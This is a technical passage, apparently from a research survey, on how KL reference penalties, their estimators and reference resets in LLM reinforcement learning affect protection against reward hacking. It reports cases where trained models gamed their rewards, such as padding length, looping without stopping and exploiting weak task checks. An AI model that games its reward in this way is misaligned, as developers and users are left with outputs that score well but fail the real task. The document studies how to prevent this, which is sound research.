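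If the reference policy chooses a hack 1% of the time, a policy that always chooses it adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, however long the response is. The wording adds nothing more if the policy writes the hack as the reference policy would have. A harmless change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* derives a similar imbalance in the training signal, where the penalty grows with length for generated text but not for decisions.

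GRPO makes the imbalance worse by putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's advantage for an early decision can include the divergence of the text that follows. In GRPO, the penalty's gradient at each token reflects only the divergence at that token, so it doesn't penalize a decision for leading to unusual text later.

The penalty does still discourage decisions that were very rare under the reference policy.

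### Quantilization by accident?

The reference penalty resembles a quantilizer, though its guarantee for rare events is much weaker. This resemblance suggests a pessimistic account of the penalty's history, in which developers added it to keep text coherent, arrived at something like quantilization by accident, and might abandon it just as easily once text stays coherent for other reasons. They could also lose the protection gradually by running several stages of RL and penalizing divergence only from the previous stage's model.

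The early papers only partly support the claim that the KL penalty protected against reward hacking by accident. The 2019 researchers used the penalty to keep the output coherent, but they also wrote that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. They therefore understood its protective role, even if they did not derive it from the theory of quantilizers. There is better support for the prediction that the penalty would be dropped. Hugging Face now calls it common practice to leave the KL term out of GRPO, citing studies which found that the term "is not essential for training with GRPO".

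### Where the roles do overlap

The confusion probably reflects a real overlap, since one KL penalty can serve both purposes. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* kept a reference penalty mainly to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, and it collapses when the policy settles on a few of them too early. GRPO then has little to learn from, because when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. The paper reports that a higher sampling temperature only delayed the collapse, and that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. It credits the penalty with sustaining entropy, stabilizing learning and reducing overfitting to spurious rewards.

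Lambert reports a similar effect in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe doesn't include one.

A tight enough reference penalty also keeps updates small. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within $d$ nats of the reference differs from it by at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ in total variation, so two successive policies that are both within 0.02 nats of the reference differ from each other by at most 0.2. From half a nat upward, this argument gives no useful limit, because total variation can never exceed 1, and language models usually drift much further than half a nat from the reference.

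How strong a penalty needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Scaling Up RL* used $\beta=0.0001$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty of that strength could make a response up to $e^{10{,}000}$ times more likely than under the reference, so the penalty offers no practical protection against reward hacking. It may still have helped keep the outputs varied, since even a weak penalty can matter when the gradient from the reward is small or noisy.

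It did not prevent every degenerate behaviour. During the third stage of training, responses suddenly became longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. The developers then changed the reward to penalize responses that didn't end properly.

Although the two constraints overlap, smooth training is not evidence against reward hacking. The studies that Hugging Face cites support training without the KL term, but they don't show whether the policy exploits its reward. Lambert's explanation for the penalty's smaller role is more relevant because it concerns the reward rather than stability: verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

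## What is lost when the reference penalty is tuned for stability or speed?

A reference penalty slows training through the same effect that gives protection. Suppose one rare behaviour earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. With small steps, the update rule from the earlier worked example makes the behaviour's log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $r-\beta x$, where $r$ is the reward and $x$ is how far the log-odds have risen. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy produces the behaviour once in a million responses, the log-odds start rising at full speed, slow to half speed once the behaviour is about 150 times more common, and stop rising when its probability reaches 0.022.

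When reward climbs faster without the reference penalty ($\beta=0$), the model may be learning a reward hack or a correct solution that the starting model rarely found.

### Which developers removed the penalty, and why

DAPO suggested removing the KL term to improve performance, according to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *GLM-5* removed it from training on reasoning problems "to accelerate RL improvement" and reports stable gains in math, science, code and tool use. GLM-5's objective still includes $\beta$, with a value of 2, but there it sets the range of probability ratios that IcePop accepts. Someone comparing $\beta$ across reports could mistake it for a very strong reference penalty.

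Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that the recipes for Moonshot AI's open models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. His account is second-hand and doesn't give Moonshot's reasons. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a weak KL penalty, if TRL's list of its settings is right. Companies with closed models generally don't publish these settings, so it is hard to tell from this evidence how often they remove the penalty.

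The most informative case is *TMAX*, in which Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained terminal agents with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks such as processing files and configuring software. They first tested a small reference penalty, which made collapses less severe, but dropped it because it lowered reward. Lambert, a co-author, reports that instability increased when a task took more than ten assistant turns and was absent below five. He thinks the main problem was drift from the policy that generated the responses rather than drift from the starting model.

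Ivison and colleagues found other ways to keep training stable. They used DPPO, computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampled more responses per task, and made the agents' environments more reliable. They were surprised that this last change could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

If the penalty's only purpose were stability, this would be a good reason to drop it, since other methods kept training stable with fewer drawbacks. But the comparison measured collapse and reward, which don't show whether the penalty was also suppressing exploits. The reasons given for DAPO and GLM-5 don't mention a test of reward hacking either.

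Gao and colleagues also set the penalty to zero in most of their RL experiments, but they had first compared the proxy reward with a gold reward, which is a relevant comparison for that decision. In their setting, the penalty widened the gap between the two. They warned that the effect of the penalty could be sensitive to hyperparameters, so their result doesn't justify removing it in general.

Stability can also be a reason to keep a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), researchers found that training easily collapsed without one, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. They suspected that the cause was specific to spatial reasoning problems. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized highly asynchronous training.

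Like the weak penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, neither penalty would do much to prevent reward hacking. Even $\beta=0.005$ allows a response to become up to $e^{200}$ times more likely when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The visual-spatial model also gamed its rewards for format and length. A developer who tunes the penalty only to prevent collapse can therefore end up with almost as little protection as one who removes it.

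### The defence from verifiable rewards

The best argument for removing the penalty is that it is less necessary when the reward is verifiable. A reward model scores any text, including text unlike its training data, and some small change will usually raise the score further. A program that compares a final answer with a known one gives no credit for length, flattery or a confident tone. Once an answer passes, the policy has nothing more to gain from that problem. The penalty still slows learning, but there are fewer errors in the reward for it to guard against.

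*GLM-5* similarly describes rule-based rewards as precise but limited to what a rule can express, and conventional reward models as more open to hacking. For general tasks, it combines both with language models that write or score evaluations, which it describes as harder to exploit but noisier.

TMax provides some evidence that training without a penalty can teach real skills. After training on terminal tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 72.2% to 93.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, using the same tools. Exploiting the terminal tasks' checks can't explain this gain, because the AIME problems have their own known answers.

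The same project also shows how unreliable verifiable rewards can be. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit the automatically generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for revealing the answer in the agent's starting files. The researchers then used the language model to repair the faulty tasks, and trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the original and repaired data separately. Training on the repaired data instead of the original raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate test of terminal skills, from 59.8% to 65.6%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, a difference not much larger than the measurement error.

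Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the model was less likely to rely on shortcuts. Some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions, since the audit also looked for ambiguous and contradictory tasks. The audit shows that many shortcuts were available, but not how often the model took them. It still affects how to interpret the test of the KL penalty, because on tasks with weak checks, a penalty could lower the reward by preventing the agent from learning either solutions or shortcuts, and only a stricter check could show which.

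A pass-or-fail reward doesn't have to come from a program. On reasoning problems, GLM-5 was trained with binary rewards from "judge models or evaluation systems". A judge model is itself learned, so the defence applies only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool. A language model, though a small one, also gave the reward in the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues where accuracy fell to 1.9%.

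Some tasks fall between these cases. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes agents that operate graphical interfaces and learn from partly verifiable rewards. For example, several clicks may be reasonable, but the check recognizes only one. The researchers trained agents with and without a KL penalty, then tested how well an offline score for individual steps predicted whether the agents completed whole tasks online.

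Across all saved versions of the models, the offline score had a correlation of 0.76 with the outcome that mattered. The correlation was only 0.63 among versions trained without the penalty, and significantly higher among those trained with it. Removing the penalty also caused a pronounced fall in entropy. The size of the difference in correlation is uncertain because the reported significance levels imply only about 14 versions without the penalty. The offline score was also an evaluation measure, not the training reward. Still, the result suggests that removing the penalty made this convenient measure a worse guide to the outcome that mattered, a loss that would not show up in the reward or in the stability of training.

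### Three estimators and their gradients

A developer can also weaken the penalty without touching $\beta$, through the formula that estimates the KL divergence. The software samples a token from the current policy and compares the probabilities that the two policies gave it. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, as in the earlier discussion of GRPO, three estimators are common:

$$k_1=-\ln q,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln q)^2,\qquad k_3=q-1-\ln q.$$

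Averaged over tokens from the current policy, $k_1$ equals the reverse KL, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. $k_3$ is never negative, has the right average, and varies little when the two policies are close, so it looks like the best choice. GRPO's developers chose it for these reasons.

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, however, and a good estimate of a quantity can have a poor gradient. The reference policy is fixed, so $\nabla\ln q=-\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ and $\nabla q=-q\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$. Differentiating each estimator as a loss term gives

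$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\ln\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_2=(-\ln q)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_3=(1-q)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta.$$

The gradient of the reverse KL itself follows from the product rule:

$$\nabla\sum\pi_\theta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(-\ln q)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last term is zero, because $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]=\nabla\sum\pi_\theta$ and probabilities add up to 1. So the gradient of $k_2$ is correct on average. The gradient of $k_1$ doesn't contain the reference policy and averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. $k_3$ replaces the correct weight $-\ln q$ with $1-q$. The two nearly agree when $q$ is close to 1, but $1-q$ can never exceed 1.

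The table shows the weight with which each loss pushes down a sampled token's probability. The last column is a bounded alternative that Liu and colleagues attribute to the model MiniMax-01 and suggest for cases that need maximum stability. Its weight is $\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

| Policy's probability | Reference's probability | $k_2$ (correct) | $k_3$ | Bounded alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
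| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | one in a million | 13.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −49 | −0.49 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for reward hacking because they describe tokens that the current policy has learned to use but the reference policy would almost never choose. The correct weight keeps growing as the gap between the two policies widens, while the $k_3$ weight is hardly larger for a token with a reference probability of one in a million than for one with a reference probability of 0.05. The bounded alternative is weaker still, especially while the new behaviour is uncommon.

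This changes where training ends up. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a hack that depends on a single token, the reference policy produces the hack only once in a million responses. With $\beta=0.1$ and unscaled rewards, the correct gradient holds the hack's probability at 0.022, while $k_3$ lets it settle at 0.90. The pull from $k_3$ on any one token is never stronger than $\beta$, so the hack keeps spreading until its advantage over the average response has shrunk to about that size. If the reference policy produced the hack only once in a billion responses, the probability with $k_3$ would still settle at 0.90 once the policy had found the hack, whereas the correct gradient would hold it to about 0.00002.

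The last row of the table shows the only case where $k_3$ is stronger. It strongly pushes up the probability of a token that has become very unlikely under the policy but is still likely under the reference policy. This helps preserve variety, but it can also cause sudden large updates.

Even the low variance of $k_3$ requires the policies to be close. Liu and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from a narrow normal distribution to a wide one, where the true value is 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, the average of $k_1$ was always within 0.01 of the true value, while the average of $k_3$ ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. RL also tends to narrow a policy, so $k_3$ could underestimate the drift during training when the drift is large.

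### Experiments with the estimators

Liu and colleagues trained two math models with GRPO, using one update per batch and $\beta=0.5$. A program checked the format of each response and compared its final answer with a known one. These are the average benchmark scores of the model with 7 billion parameters, in per cent:

| KL term in the loss | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 |
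| None | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| $k_1$ | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| $k_2$ | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| $k_3$ | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As expected from the gradients, $k_1$ scored about the same as no penalty. Late in the run, the policy trained with $k_1$ drifted further from the reference policy than the one trained without a penalty, probably because of the added noise. $k_2$ kept the policy closest to the reference and gave the steadiest training. $k_3$ allowed more drift and more variable rewards, but it scored slightly higher than $k_2$ on both averages. Results for the smaller model were similar.

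A developer who looked only at these scores would remove the penalty or, if keeping it, choose the weaker of the two estimators that work at all. But $\beta=0.5$ is a severe setting: with rewards between 0 and 1 and no rescaling, the optimal policy could make no response more than about 7.4 times as likely as before. The model also started with only 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a science test where guessing would score about 25% because most questions have four options. It probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form. RL without a penalty raised this score to 81.7%, which suggests that the penalty mainly stopped the model from learning the answer format, a harmless change. Since answers to math problems are hard to fake, the experiment also had few exploits for any penalty to prevent.

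*A Comedy of Estimators* compares estimators both in the loss and in the reward. A penalty in the loss has the gradients derived above. A penalty in the reward lowers the advantage of each sampled response, so the estimator's value, rather than its derivative, becomes the weight on $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$. This reverses the ranking of the estimators, and in the reward $k_1$ has exactly the correct weight, $-\ln q$.

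$k_3$ is badly wrong there. In the last row of the first table, the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference policy chooses half the time. The correct weight is −3.9, which raises the token's probability. Using $k_3$ in the reward gives a weight of +45, which pushes the policy further from the reference.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math problems, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The results matched this analysis:

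- **$k_3$ in the reward** caused a partial or complete collapse at every coefficient.
- **$k_1$ in the loss** was unstable at the two higher coefficients for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. When Qwen took four updates per batch, it collapsed at every coefficient. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled those without a penalty.
- **$k_3$ in the loss**, GRPO's choice, was stable, although its gradient is wrong for the reverse KL.
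- **$k_1$ in the reward** was also stable and scored higher. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative advantage over $k_3$ in the loss was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions. For Llama it was 16% and 4%.

In one test, researchers put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the two weights add up. For $k_3$, the sum is $(q-1-\ln q)+(1-q)=-\ln q$, so the errors cancel and the correct weight remains. The problem with $k_3$ therefore lies in how software uses it. Using $k_3$ in both places did best on the college science questions, while $k_1$ in the reward did best on math.

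The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a correct gradient helps. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, $k_2$ scored slightly below $k_3$, while in *A Comedy of Estimators* the correct version performed better. The studies used different coefficients and different penalties. Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ in the loss and $k_1$ in the reward have the same average gradient, but their proof treats a whole response as a single action. The equivalence fails in software that applies $k_2$ token by token, because only a penalty in the reward lets the penalties on later tokens affect the gradient for earlier ones.

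Taking several updates per batch causes a further error when the KL term is in the loss. The term should average over responses from the current policy, but the batch came from the rollout policy. Liu and colleagues report that implementations usually omit the reweighting needed to correct for this. *From Estimation to Optimization* explains that PPO avoids the error because its penalty is part of the advantage, which the probability ratio already reweights.

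Both studies judged the estimators by benchmark accuracy and training stability. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, lower coefficients gave higher scores with both stable single-placement versions, as expected when a reliable program checks the answers. Neither study trained on a reward with known flaws to measure how much more exploitation $k_3$ allows, so the evidence that it gives weaker protection against rare exploits is mathematical.

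GLM-5's developers found that training for one goal after another could gradually degrade earlier skills, so they added a final stage in which the model learns from the last checkpoints of the preceding stages. The advantage for each token is $\ln(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$, which has the same effect as a correctly weighted KL penalty toward the teacher with no other reward. This can recover skills that later training had weakened. But some of the teachers were themselves trained with RL without a reference penalty, and if one of them had learned a hack, this stage would help preserve it.

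## What happens when the reference policy is itself updated?

A developer can leave $\beta$ and the KL estimator unchanged and still loosen a reference penalty by replacing the reference policy during training. Several published training recipes now include such reference resets. The procedure is simple:

1. Freeze a copy of the starting model as the reference policy.
2. Train with the usual penalty toward that copy, for a set number of steps or until progress stalls.
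3. Replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. Some developers also clear the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each step.
4. Continue training with the same $\beta$, and repeat.

Right after a reset, the policy and its reference are identical, so the KL penalty is zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains multimodal models on progressively harder examples, presents the reset as an advantage because a distant starting model no longer constrains the policy.

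### What a single reset permits

If every stage reaches its optimum, $n$ stages with the same reward are equivalent to one stage with a fixed penalty of $\beta/n$, as shown earlier. The first reset can matter most. In the earlier example, where the reference policy produces a hack once in a million responses, a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ holds the hack's probability at 0.022. After one reset, the same penalty lets it reach 0.998.

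A reset also changes which behaviours the penalty can undo. Suppose the probability of a hack has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 when the developer corrects the reward, so that the hack earns no more than any other response. With the original reference, the optimal policy goes back to hacking once in a thousand responses. If the reference was reset to the hacking policy before the correction, the optimal policy still hacks half the time, because the new reference hacks at that rate.

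Resetting with every new batch would leave only a limit on each update, but published recipes use much longer intervals.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

Ackermann and colleagues trace reference resets to NVIDIA's ProRL, which introduced them to stop the KL term from dominating the reward. The follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL*, likewise explains that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss as training went on, slowing the policy's improvement. The developers reset both the reference and the optimizer when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving.

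The developers trained the model in eight successive runs. The first ended with instability and falling validation scores. When they extended it, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference policy and continued with the same settings, validation scores rose again. Runs 6 and 7 included two more resets and raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32. The last run doubled the maximum response length during training. Average scores improved over the starting model by 14.7% in math, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

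These gains come from the whole training recipe. Part of the improvement on logic puzzles was probably in formatting, since the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag even on easy puzzles. Comparing an extension of the first run with a reset is more informative, but the reset changes both the reference policy and the optimizer state, so we can't tell which change helped. It is also unclear how the penalty became so influential at $\beta=0.0001$, where even 100 nats of divergence lowers the reward by only 0.01. The reward may have been providing little gradient by then, or the estimator may have given a few tokens very large values.

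A fall in validation scores is a better trigger for stopping or resetting than the training reward, because a policy that has only memorized its training problems will do badly on new ones. But if the same flaw in a checking program affects both sets of problems, an exploit raises both scores and the trigger never fires.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. It also confirms the coefficient of 0.001 and the very loose clip that Hugging Face lists. Each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, which the developers split into 16 batches, with one training step per batch. The rollout policy therefore changed every 16 steps, and the reference policy changed once every 25 rounds.

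DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with RL alone, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals of 400. If each interval had reached its optimum, the whole run would have been equivalent to a fixed penalty of about 0.00004. Updating the reference policy removed little protection against reward hacking, because the original coefficient of 0.001 was already too weak to offer much.

DeepSeek's developers relied on other protections. For reasoning tasks, they used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models, which they had found susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale RL. They did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage. They found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, so they applied early stopping to the part of the reward they trusted least.

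The DeepSeekMath paper also describes an iterative version of GRPO that combines resets with a changing reward. Each iteration resets the reference to the current policy and trains the reward model further on the policy's newer responses. The $\beta/n$ rule assumes a fixed reward, so it no longer applies exactly. If the updated reward model recognizes a hack, the hack stops becoming more common. But if the hack was already common at the time of the reset, the new reward has to remove it without help from the penalty.

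### Resets can improve the gold reward

So far, resets seem to give up protection gradually, but the strongest evidence against this comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who tested resets with a gold reward. On the Reddit summarization task, they treated an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used it to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, on which they trained the proxy reward models. They then trained four policies with GRPO, with and without resets. In the runs with resets, they reset the reference every 200 steps instead of waiting for progress to stall.

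The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the data set.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably and made almost no difference to the fourth, which had the highest score without them. The smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one without them.

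A weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers tried a range of fixed coefficients with Pythia 1B, and none did as well as the resets. One comparison was between a fixed penalty of 0.06 and resets at 0.3. By the $\beta/n$ rule, 0.3 is equivalent to a fixed coefficient of 0.05 to 0.06 after five or six stages, so the two runs should by then have similar proxy rewards. At step 1,200 they did, but the summaries from the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

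Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the optimum that training finds. An optimum is sharp if a small change to the policy lowers the reward a lot, and flat if such a change barely affects the reward. They argue that a slight change to a response seldom changes its true quality much, so a narrow peak in the proxy reward is likely to be an error, and a policy at a flat optimum is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

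To test this, they changed the policy's weights slightly in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in reward. They also measured how well the proxy predicted the gold model's choices between the policy's summaries. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next stage then started where the proxy was more reliable.

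This account also explains why it can help to keep training after the reward has stopped rising. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets generally gave a better gold reward for the same KL divergence. But longer intervals also mean fewer resets, and therefore a stronger penalty toward the starting model by the end, so this test can't separate the two effects.

The mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. It assumes that responses vary continuously, with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose from a list of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't rule out optima that are flat but wrong. A reward model's preference for long answers could produce one, since small edits to a long answer leave it long.

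### What the gold-model test can show

The experiment shows that a policy can move further from the starting model without worse reward hacking, and that the path it takes matters as well as how far it is allowed to move. Gold reward is the right evidence here because the two methods would have looked equivalent on proxy reward alone.

But the gold model is a learned reward model too. If it overrates a certain style, summaries in that style score higher even if people would dislike them. A win rate can also hide rare but serious failures. If one summary in a thousand became disastrous, the rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The policies had at most 2.8 billion parameters and wrote summaries of at most 106 tokens, so they had fewer opportunities for elaborate hacks than an agent with access to a computer.

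The result also depends on using a strong penalty within each stage. The Pythia experiments with resets used coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, several times larger than those tested without resets. The coefficients in *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL* are hundreds to thousands of times smaller. Reward scales differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but a test with a substantial penalty in every stage provides little evidence about runs where the penalty was always weak.

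It also does not show that resets can continue indefinitely. At $\beta=0.3$ with a reset every 200 steps, a run of 10,000 steps would be equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.006, a tenth of the fixed coefficient in the comparison above. Even in short runs, the benefit varies with the task. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, resets did not consistently beat a fixed penalty.

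### Moving the reference in preference training

Resets can also help methods that have no separate reward model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied resets to DPO and two related methods. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response and shifts that probability to responses that aren't in the data, some of which may be poor.

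The researchers suspected that this becomes hard to reverse because DPO's gradient for a pair shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. The gradient's weight is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference, but only about 0.007 when the gap, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches 5. A reset returns the weight to 0.5, so training can act on the pair again.

The drawback of resetting the reference is that the policy can learn the same preference more than once. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time. At DPO's optimum, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference. If training then resets the reference to the current policy and repeats the same data, the ratio grows by that factor again. After five complete stages, without any new evidence, the policy is where a single stage would have taken it if people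 had preferred the first response 99.9% of the time.

Gorbatovski and colleagues call their method a "Trust Region" approach because each reference defines a region around a recent policy. They acknowledge that it relaxes the limit on distance from the starting model, but argue that moving away is not bad in itself if quality improves. Quality often did improve in their tests. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the win rates of the three methods rose by 8.4, 14.3 and 15 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4. On 150 provocative prompts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way also scored better than one trained the standard way at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

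Ackermann and colleagues did not reproduce this advantage. In their summarization experiment, DPO with resets scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO for both Pythia models and slightly higher for both Qwen models, and no difference exceeded two points. They suggest that flatter optima matter less for DPO because it has no reward model with narrow peaks to exploit. Differences in data, settings and judges could also explain why the two studies disagree.

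Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a soft update, which moves the reference's weights only part of the way toward the current policy at every step. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, moving 50 to 60 per cent of the way worked best. A soft update makes each change smaller, but the starting model's share in the reference keeps shrinking. At 50 per cent, that share is less than a thousandth after ten updates.

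### Keeping part of the original reference

He and colleagues also use a moving reference, but the original model keeps a constant weight in it. Their merged penalty, described earlier, pulls the policy toward a mixture proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ the latest policy. For example, suppose the original model gives two responses probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, while the latest policy gives each 0.5. The reference then gives the first response a probability of about 0.09 when $\alpha=0.5$ and about 0.39 when $\alpha=0.1$.

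He and colleagues solve the problem for one round and don't derive what happens when the rounds repeat. The earlier calculation for a single hack, which gave a long-run penalty of $\alpha\beta$, extends to every response. After $n$ rounds with a fixed reward, the equivalent fixed penalty toward the original model is

$$\beta_n=\frac{\alpha\beta}{1-(1-\alpha)^n}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes $\beta/n$, the result for full resets.

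The next table compares four ways of handling the reference policy when $\beta=1$ and every round reaches its optimum. Each entry is the fixed penalty toward the original model that would give the same policy. The calculation for the soft update is approximate because it mixes log-probabilities instead of weights.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | He and colleagues' mixture, $\alpha=0.1$ | Soft update, 50% | Full reset |
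|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first few rounds, the mixture loosens the penalty about as fast as the other moving references. They differ in long runs, where even a 10% share for the original model sets a lower limit on the penalty's strength. This limit protects against reward hacking only if $\alpha\beta$ is large enough for the reward.

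On a helpfulness task, standard PPO's responses beat the original model's 80.9% of the time. PPO with the merged penalty won 88.4% of the time without clipping and 90.4% with it. The judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which apparently also supplied the training reward, so responses that exploited its mistakes would have won too.

The methods also differ in how strongly they restrain drift. PPO used a coefficient of 0.03. The long-run limit $\alpha\beta$ was 0.006 for the variant without clipping ($\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.02$) and 0.009 for the other variant ($\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.01$). Both are weaker than 0.01, the smallest coefficient the researchers tried for PPO. The variants also used three times PPO's learning rate and passed over each batch once instead of four times. Some of their advantage may therefore come from a looser penalty or different optimization settings.

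This objection is weaker against the other main comparison. He et al. also turned their objective into a form of weighted imitation called DAR, which trains the policy to repeat its own responses, with more weight on the better ones. With GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge, DAR's responses beat the original model's 92.4% of the time on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. DAR's long-run penalty coefficient was 0.005 and GRPO's was 0.04, but the researchers also tried GRPO coefficients as low as 0.001, so merely weakening GRPO's penalty apparently did not produce the same result.

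DAR's protection may be weaker than $\alpha\beta$ suggests. It weights each response by $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^{\alpha}e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage in standard deviations, and caps the result at 20 to keep training stable. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the advantage factor alone is about 485 million for a response one standard deviation above average. The reference factor doesn't lower that response's final weight until the response is $e^{170}$ times as likely as it was under the original model. The cap can therefore cancel much of the reference penalty on responses that score well.

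The reference still affects responses closer to the average, which don't reach the cap, and changing it made a visible difference in practice. As He and colleagues lowered $\alpha$, measured performance improved and responses grew longer. When they set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the original model from the reference, they saw reward hacking. The policy wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

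## Does a reference penalty reduce reward hacking in experiments?

The result from He and colleagues suggests that a penalty toward the original model can prevent some reward hacking, but more direct experiments have given conflicting results about how much. A good test needs a reward with real flaws, a check on quality that training doesn't use, and runs that differ only in the penalty. Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such tests in 2022, using a "gold" reward model as the check on quality.

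### Gold reward at equal KL divergence

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The proxy reward models trained on these labels had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

As policies trained against the proxies with PPO moved away from the initial model, the gold reward followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then

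$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy reward model. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero at about 55 nats and reaches −1.5 at 100.

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had about the same gold reward as policies trained without one. The penalty therefore only changed how far training moved along the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as early stopping would.

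Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't make a given amount of drift less harmful, but a penalty could still prevent a lot of harm by limiting drift in a run that nobody stops in time. Suppose that in the example above, a run with a penalty settles at 7.4 nats, while a run without one drifts to 100. The first ends with a gold reward of 1.36 and the second with −1.5, even though both methods give the same gold reward at equal KL divergence.

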